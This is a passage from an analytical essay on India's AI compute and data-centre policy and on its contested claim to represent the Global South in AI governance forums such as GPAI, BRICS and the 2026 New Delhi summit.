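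The government can fairly reply that the programme is young, since the portal opened only in March 2025, and that it has already produced results. According to the August answer to parliament, Sarvam has since launched two language models, Gnani.AI a speech model and BharatGen several multilingual models, all with the mission's support, and public bodies have started using 20 AI tools from its competitions. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* presents cheap access for start-ups and universities as the main achievement. It also acknowledges that GPUs come mainly from one country, so India's public compute depends on foreign suppliers.

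Joshi's example of managing that dependence is a supercomputer in India that the United Arab Emirates agreed in February 2026 to pay for. It will use American chips, but India's rules will govern it and the data must stay in the country. India would control the data without owning the technology, which is probably as much sovereignty as it can get for now. India would still need the Americans for spare parts and the next generation of chips.

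### Who the new data centres serve

Private companies are building far more computing capacity than the state. Yotta alone plans to order 95,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). That is two and a half times the public pool. Rhodium Group estimates that investors, encouraged by a 20-year tax holiday, committed over $300 billion to Indian data centres in the past year. It expects capacity to at least triple within three years.

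Rhodium Group also expects these centres to serve mainly foreign customers, because demand at home is too low to fill them, and thinks this will draw India closer to the United States. India's share of the world's compute could then rise considerably without Indians being able to use much more of it, though they would still live beside the data centres. In Thane, near Mumbai, residents are fighting an Amazon data centre that they fear will strain power and water supplies, according to *Modi wants India to power the AI age. Residents are pushing back* (2026), a Reuters story published by Arab News. One of them, an engineer named Tushar Shetty, had bought a 21st-floor flat five months earlier and now looks out on red earth where there used to be trees. Amazon says it will not use water for cooling or take power from homes.

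Residents can do little to check such assurances in advance. The government told parliament in August that AI data centres do not need environmental clearance as such, according to Business Standard's *AI data centres don't need standalone environmental clearance, says govt* (2026). Singh and colleagues point out that the government's efficiency guidelines are only advisory. They expect data centres to use 358 billion litres of water a year by 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure may be too high, since their own estimate of water use per megawatt implies about 38 billion litres. Even so, most of the centres are in cities already short of water.

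Rhodium Group expects opposition to grow. Indian states have justified cheap land and power for data centres by promising jobs, but data centres employ too few people for that promise to be kept.

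## India's claim to speak for the Global South

Modi presents India's work on AI as also serving other countries. He told the BRICS countries that India had always felt bound "to rise above self interest" for the sake of humanity, according to narendramodi.in. He casts India as an advocate, host, example and supplier.

India advocates on behalf of other countries. In his closing remarks in Paris in February 2025, Modi asked for GPAI to become "more inclusive of the Global South and its priorities, concerns and needs", according to PMIndia. He also offered to host the next AI summit. At the BRICS summit that July, he complained that the Global South had often faced "double standards", according to PMIndia's text. When the AI summit opened in New Delhi, a year after the Paris meeting, he called it a matter of pride for the whole Global South.

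Modi told the BRICS leaders in 2025 that the Global South had many expectations of them and that they should "Lead by Example", according to PMIndia. India's examples were its uses of AI in farming, health, education and government. India also offers other countries its digital public infrastructure. It is one of ten pilot countries in an AI programme run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. India contributes its model of shared compute, open datasets and digital public infrastructure to the programme, according to Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026).

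India's claim to be an advocate for the Global South is harder to establish than its claims to be a host or a supplier. A host needs countries to attend, and a supplier needs something to provide, but an advocate needs the consent of the countries it speaks for, or at least some results to show them.

### Who can join GPAI

GPAI had 29 members in 2023, including the European Union. In July 2024, while India held the chair, the members agreed in New Delhi to merge GPAI with the OECD's AI work. The new partnership had 44 countries on six continents, according to GPAI's report on the meeting.

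This was less progress towards what Modi wanted than it sounds, because the partnership simply combined the OECD's members with GPAI's, so every newcomer was an OECD country. The partnership has 38 OECD members and six others, including India. A few OECD members, such as Mexico and Colombia, are developing countries too, but the merger left out most of the Global South.

Other countries, including developing ones, may join if they commit to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles from 2019. A government in Zambia might not object to any of them, but it would still be signing up to rules that a group of mostly rich countries wrote.

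Modi's complaint in Paris was therefore fair, but India shares the responsibility. In the same report, the IT minister, Vaishnaw, presented the merger as proof of "India's leadership in the global AI discourse". Seven months later, Modi asked for the partnership to become "truly global" but did not propose different terms of entry.

### From rule-taker to rule-shaper

When he opened the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, Modi complained more broadly about who writes the rules. He compared global governance to a pyramid, with power at the top and the countries that live with the decisions below it. He said the Global South was in the front row of crises and "the back row of decision-making", according to Prokerala's *Must strive to transform Global South from 'rule-taker to rule-shaper'* (2026). He wanted to turn this "pyramid of privilege" into a "platform of partnership".

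He said that AI, cyberspace, outer space, biotechnology and other critical technologies were "defining future rules", and that the Global South had to change from a "rule-taker" into a "rule-shaper". He said BRICS could help by giving its young diplomats and policymakers legal expertise and training in negotiation.

The training is a modest idea but probably the most useful one in the speech. A small country may send one diplomat to talks on technical standards, while a large one sends engineers and lawyers. Training would help that diplomat spot a clause that shuts out her country's companies. It would not get her invited to more meetings or give her government more bargaining power.

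Modi also asked BRICS to draw up ten proposals for reforming global governance and turn them into a roadmap by its next summit. He did not list the proposals, but he wanted them to cover representation, responsiveness and rule-making. China will host that summit when it holds the BRICS presidency in 2027.

In part of the speech, Modi made a case for India in particular. He said that reform of the UN Security Council could not wait, and that countries that drive economic growth should have an appropriate role in governing the world economy. That standard favors India, which is large and growing fast, and does very little for Malawi. A stronger India might use its position to help Malawi, but Malawi would still depend on another country to speak for it.

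### What the forums agreed

The BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance of July 2025 contains the strongest language on access. The leaders declared that every country has the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI", whatever its stage of development. They supported cooperation to ease access to AI technology and "critical components", which presumably include chips, and to remove financial barriers to research. They encouraged open models that need few resources, and opposed the use of technical standards to keep developing countries out of markets. They also warned that countries could become dependent in new ways if a few actors controlled artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

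The leaders described all this as guidelines for countries to apply through their own laws or international frameworks. They pledged no money, chips or models.

They also wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and said that countries must avoid duplicated efforts "at all costs". Modi welcomed the statement and, in his next sentence, invited the leaders to India's AI summit, which is not a UN meeting. The statement allows other forums a complementary role, which makes the invitation less inconsistent with it, but it is still difficult to call for one central forum while hosting another.

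A more practical agreement might include the BRICS compute hub proposed in *Bridging the AI Divide*, by the think tank ORF America. Member countries and their New Development Bank would fund the hub, and members would use it to build models suited to their own languages and economies. In 2025 Modi praised the bank as a credible alternative for the Global South, but he asked it to protect its credit rating and respond to demand, and did not suggest that it buy compute. He did propose a shared repository of science and research. American export controls would also make it hard to equip the hub with Nvidia chips if China and Russia could use them.

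The New Delhi AI summit of February 2026 had far more signatories. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the European Union and IFAD, a UN fund for rural development. The signatories recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and said they "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. They described the charter as a "voluntary and non-binding framework" to promote access to foundational AI resources and support local innovation.

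In diplomatic language, to take note of a document is to acknowledge that it exists without endorsing it. The short declaration contains the word "voluntary" ten times, but no sum of money and no promise of compute or models. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, also criticised the signatories for sidestepping the concentration of computing power, data and know-how in a few economies and companies, which is Modi's own main complaint.

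Officials had settled the declaration's weak language at least nine days before Modi told the summit that AI must be democratised, so last-minute bargaining does not explain it. A draft dated 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text, including the "voluntary and non-binding" charter.

Comparing the two texts suggests why neither delivered much. The BRICS leaders could agree on bold language partly because the United States, which has most of the world's compute, is not a member. India got the United States to sign the New Delhi document, but nothing in it called on the United States to do anything.

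India has suggested a more concrete measure, a platform called Maitri that would share compute, data and models as digital public goods, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. Maitri was still a proposal when Saurabh Garg described it in the panel discussion reported there. Another panellist, Vilas Dhar, compared the idea of AI "diffusion" to trickle-down economics and argued that institutions would have to intervene. His objection also applies to the charter, since a country can praise diffusion without doing anything to bring it about.

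The large sums announced in New Delhi came from companies, and much of the money was for India itself. Nolan reports that Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology in India alone within two years. Hosting has clearly been good for India, but the benefit to the countries it invited is harder to find.

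BRICS leaders returned to AI in their New Delhi declaration of September 2026, recognising that it offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development for all, according to a report from China's state news agency, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026). The report mentions no AI fund or offer of chips or models, and the declaration is a political statement rather than a treaty. *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (The Mainstream, 2026) reports that BRICS foreign ministers had stressed cooperation in May to make AI resources more accessible. *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that members of BRICS parliaments backed equitable access for the Global South in October.

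So BRICS bodies keep endorsing access without saying who will provide it. Modi seems aware of the problem. After the leaders adopted the September declaration, he said it was now their responsibility to "convert these resolutions into concrete results", according to IANS's *New Delhi Declaration gives clear direction to shared resolve* (2026).

### Do other countries accept the claim?

Some of the evidence that Global South countries accept India's claim to speak for them comes from India itself. The report on the 2024 GPAI meeting lists as one outcome that these countries "acknowledged and appreciated" India's role in giving them a voice. Indian officials organised the summit and wrote the report's forewords, so this is weak evidence.

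The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, is a better source, though India is a member. Its *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) credits the New Delhi summit with putting the concerns of the Global South at the core of its discussions and drawing attention to the need to democratise AI resources. Even the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the summit as a platform for the Global South to assert its technological sovereignty. These comments praise India as a host, but they do not show that other governments want India to negotiate for them.

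The list of signatories is also mixed evidence. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries signed. Kenya, Egypt and Ethiopia did, but Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, did not. Neither did South Africa, a fellow BRICS member that had hosted the G20 summit where Modi proposed his global compact three months earlier. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*, so more than two dozen seem to have come without signing. Some may just have been slow to sign, since Nolan counted 88 endorsers a few days after the summit and the official list now has 92.

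India's best result as an advocate for the Global South came in September 2023, when the G20, which India then chaired, admitted the African Union as a permanent member. This gave African governments a seat of their own, which is worth more than a promise from India to raise their concerns. Modi has not won anything comparable for them in AI governance.

India may have more to offer the Global South as an example than as a spokesman. The German research institute GIGA (2026) summarised India's message in New Delhi as saying that governments that cannot outspend big technology companies can still shape their AI futures through public investment, targeted rules and partnerships, and can favour compact, cheap systems over giant ones. That is sensible advice for Ghana or Bangladesh, and they can follow it without accepting India's claim to speak for them. They should study the idle GPUs in India's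 programme before they copy it.

### Brazil and China

Brazil also speaks for the Global South on AI. BRICS issued its 2025 statement under Brazil's presidency, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva used that year's summit to warn against AI becoming a privilege of the few. The official Brazilian account by D'Auria stresses fair and equitable access for all countries, in terms similar to Modi's. Brazil can reasonably claim that it secured a detailed BRICS text on access seven months before the New Delhi summit.

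China has a stronger claim as a supplier because it makes the best open-weight models, while India's shared platform is still an idea. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. But one participant at India's summit called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, which noted that the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year.

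China is one of the two countries that dominate AI, so it is an odd representative for countries that have none. India can more credibly claim to share their problem, but for the same reason it has less to give them. Developing countries do not have to choose a single champion and can use Chinese models, copy Indian payment systems and vote with Brazil at the UN.

### Between Washington and the rest

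On the sidelines of its own AI summit in February, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of semiconductors among strategic partners and counter China's AI efforts. According to Nolan, its members already included Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel, and India's entry marked a warming of relations after a quarrel over Russian oil. India has obvious reasons to join, since it has few advanced chips of its own and Modi has long complained about countries that use technology as a weapon. But by joining, India took a side in the contest between the two AI powers while presenting itself as the voice of the Global South.

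At the same summit, the American government rejected much of what Modi asks for. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke against centralised oversight of AI. He offered countries "sovereign AI capability", by which he meant building their own systems on American technology. He argued that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country and said that "America wants to help".

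Kratsios is right about self-sufficiency, and many governments would gladly accept his help. His offer would give them wider use of AI, which is part of what Modi wants. But it would not make them "rule-shapers", and they would depend on American companies for the foundations of whatever they built.

In October 2026, Rhodium Group argued that India's position no longer fits its tradition of non-alignment. It wrote that a country that hosts foreign compute, runs foreign models and sells their deployment abroad "cannot be neutral in this geopolitical climate". It also pointed out that India has been willing to use its security powers against Chinese technology firms.

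"Cannot" is too strong, because India could do business with both the United States and China for years. Rhodium Group itself expects Chinese developers short of compute to want to rent India's spare capacity as long as American export controls allow remote access. It also says India's alignment will depend partly on what Washington offers.

Neutrality may be the wrong test of India's claim to speak for the Global South. A hospital in Tanzania that needs a cheap diagnostic model has little reason to care whether India leans towards Washington, but more reason to care what India asks for in return. Rhodium Group expects India to insist on three things for itself: reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a strategic role in allied production.

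India also has a conflict of interest. Rhodium Group thinks India's IT industry could bring American AI to markets in the Global South that American companies struggle to reach alone. Indian firms would then earn money from the kind of dependence that Modi, as an advocate, complains about. Customers might still be better off, because Indian engineers would adapt the American models to local needs. But India would have less reason to want those customers to build their own models.

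India replies that it works with everyone. Modi told BRICS in 2025 that India was committed to "working shoulder-to-shoulder with all our partners". His government has acted on this by joining Pax Silica in February 2026, agreeing a joint statement on AI cooperation with Japan in July, according to narendramodi.in, and hosting Xi in September. Having several partners makes a country harder for any one of them to coerce, and an advocate may achieve more if Washington listens to it.

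That last argument works only if India uses its influence for others. The closest Modi has come to doing so was at Evian, when he asked the United States and the rest of the G7 for broad access to frontier models, though even then he singled out democracies.
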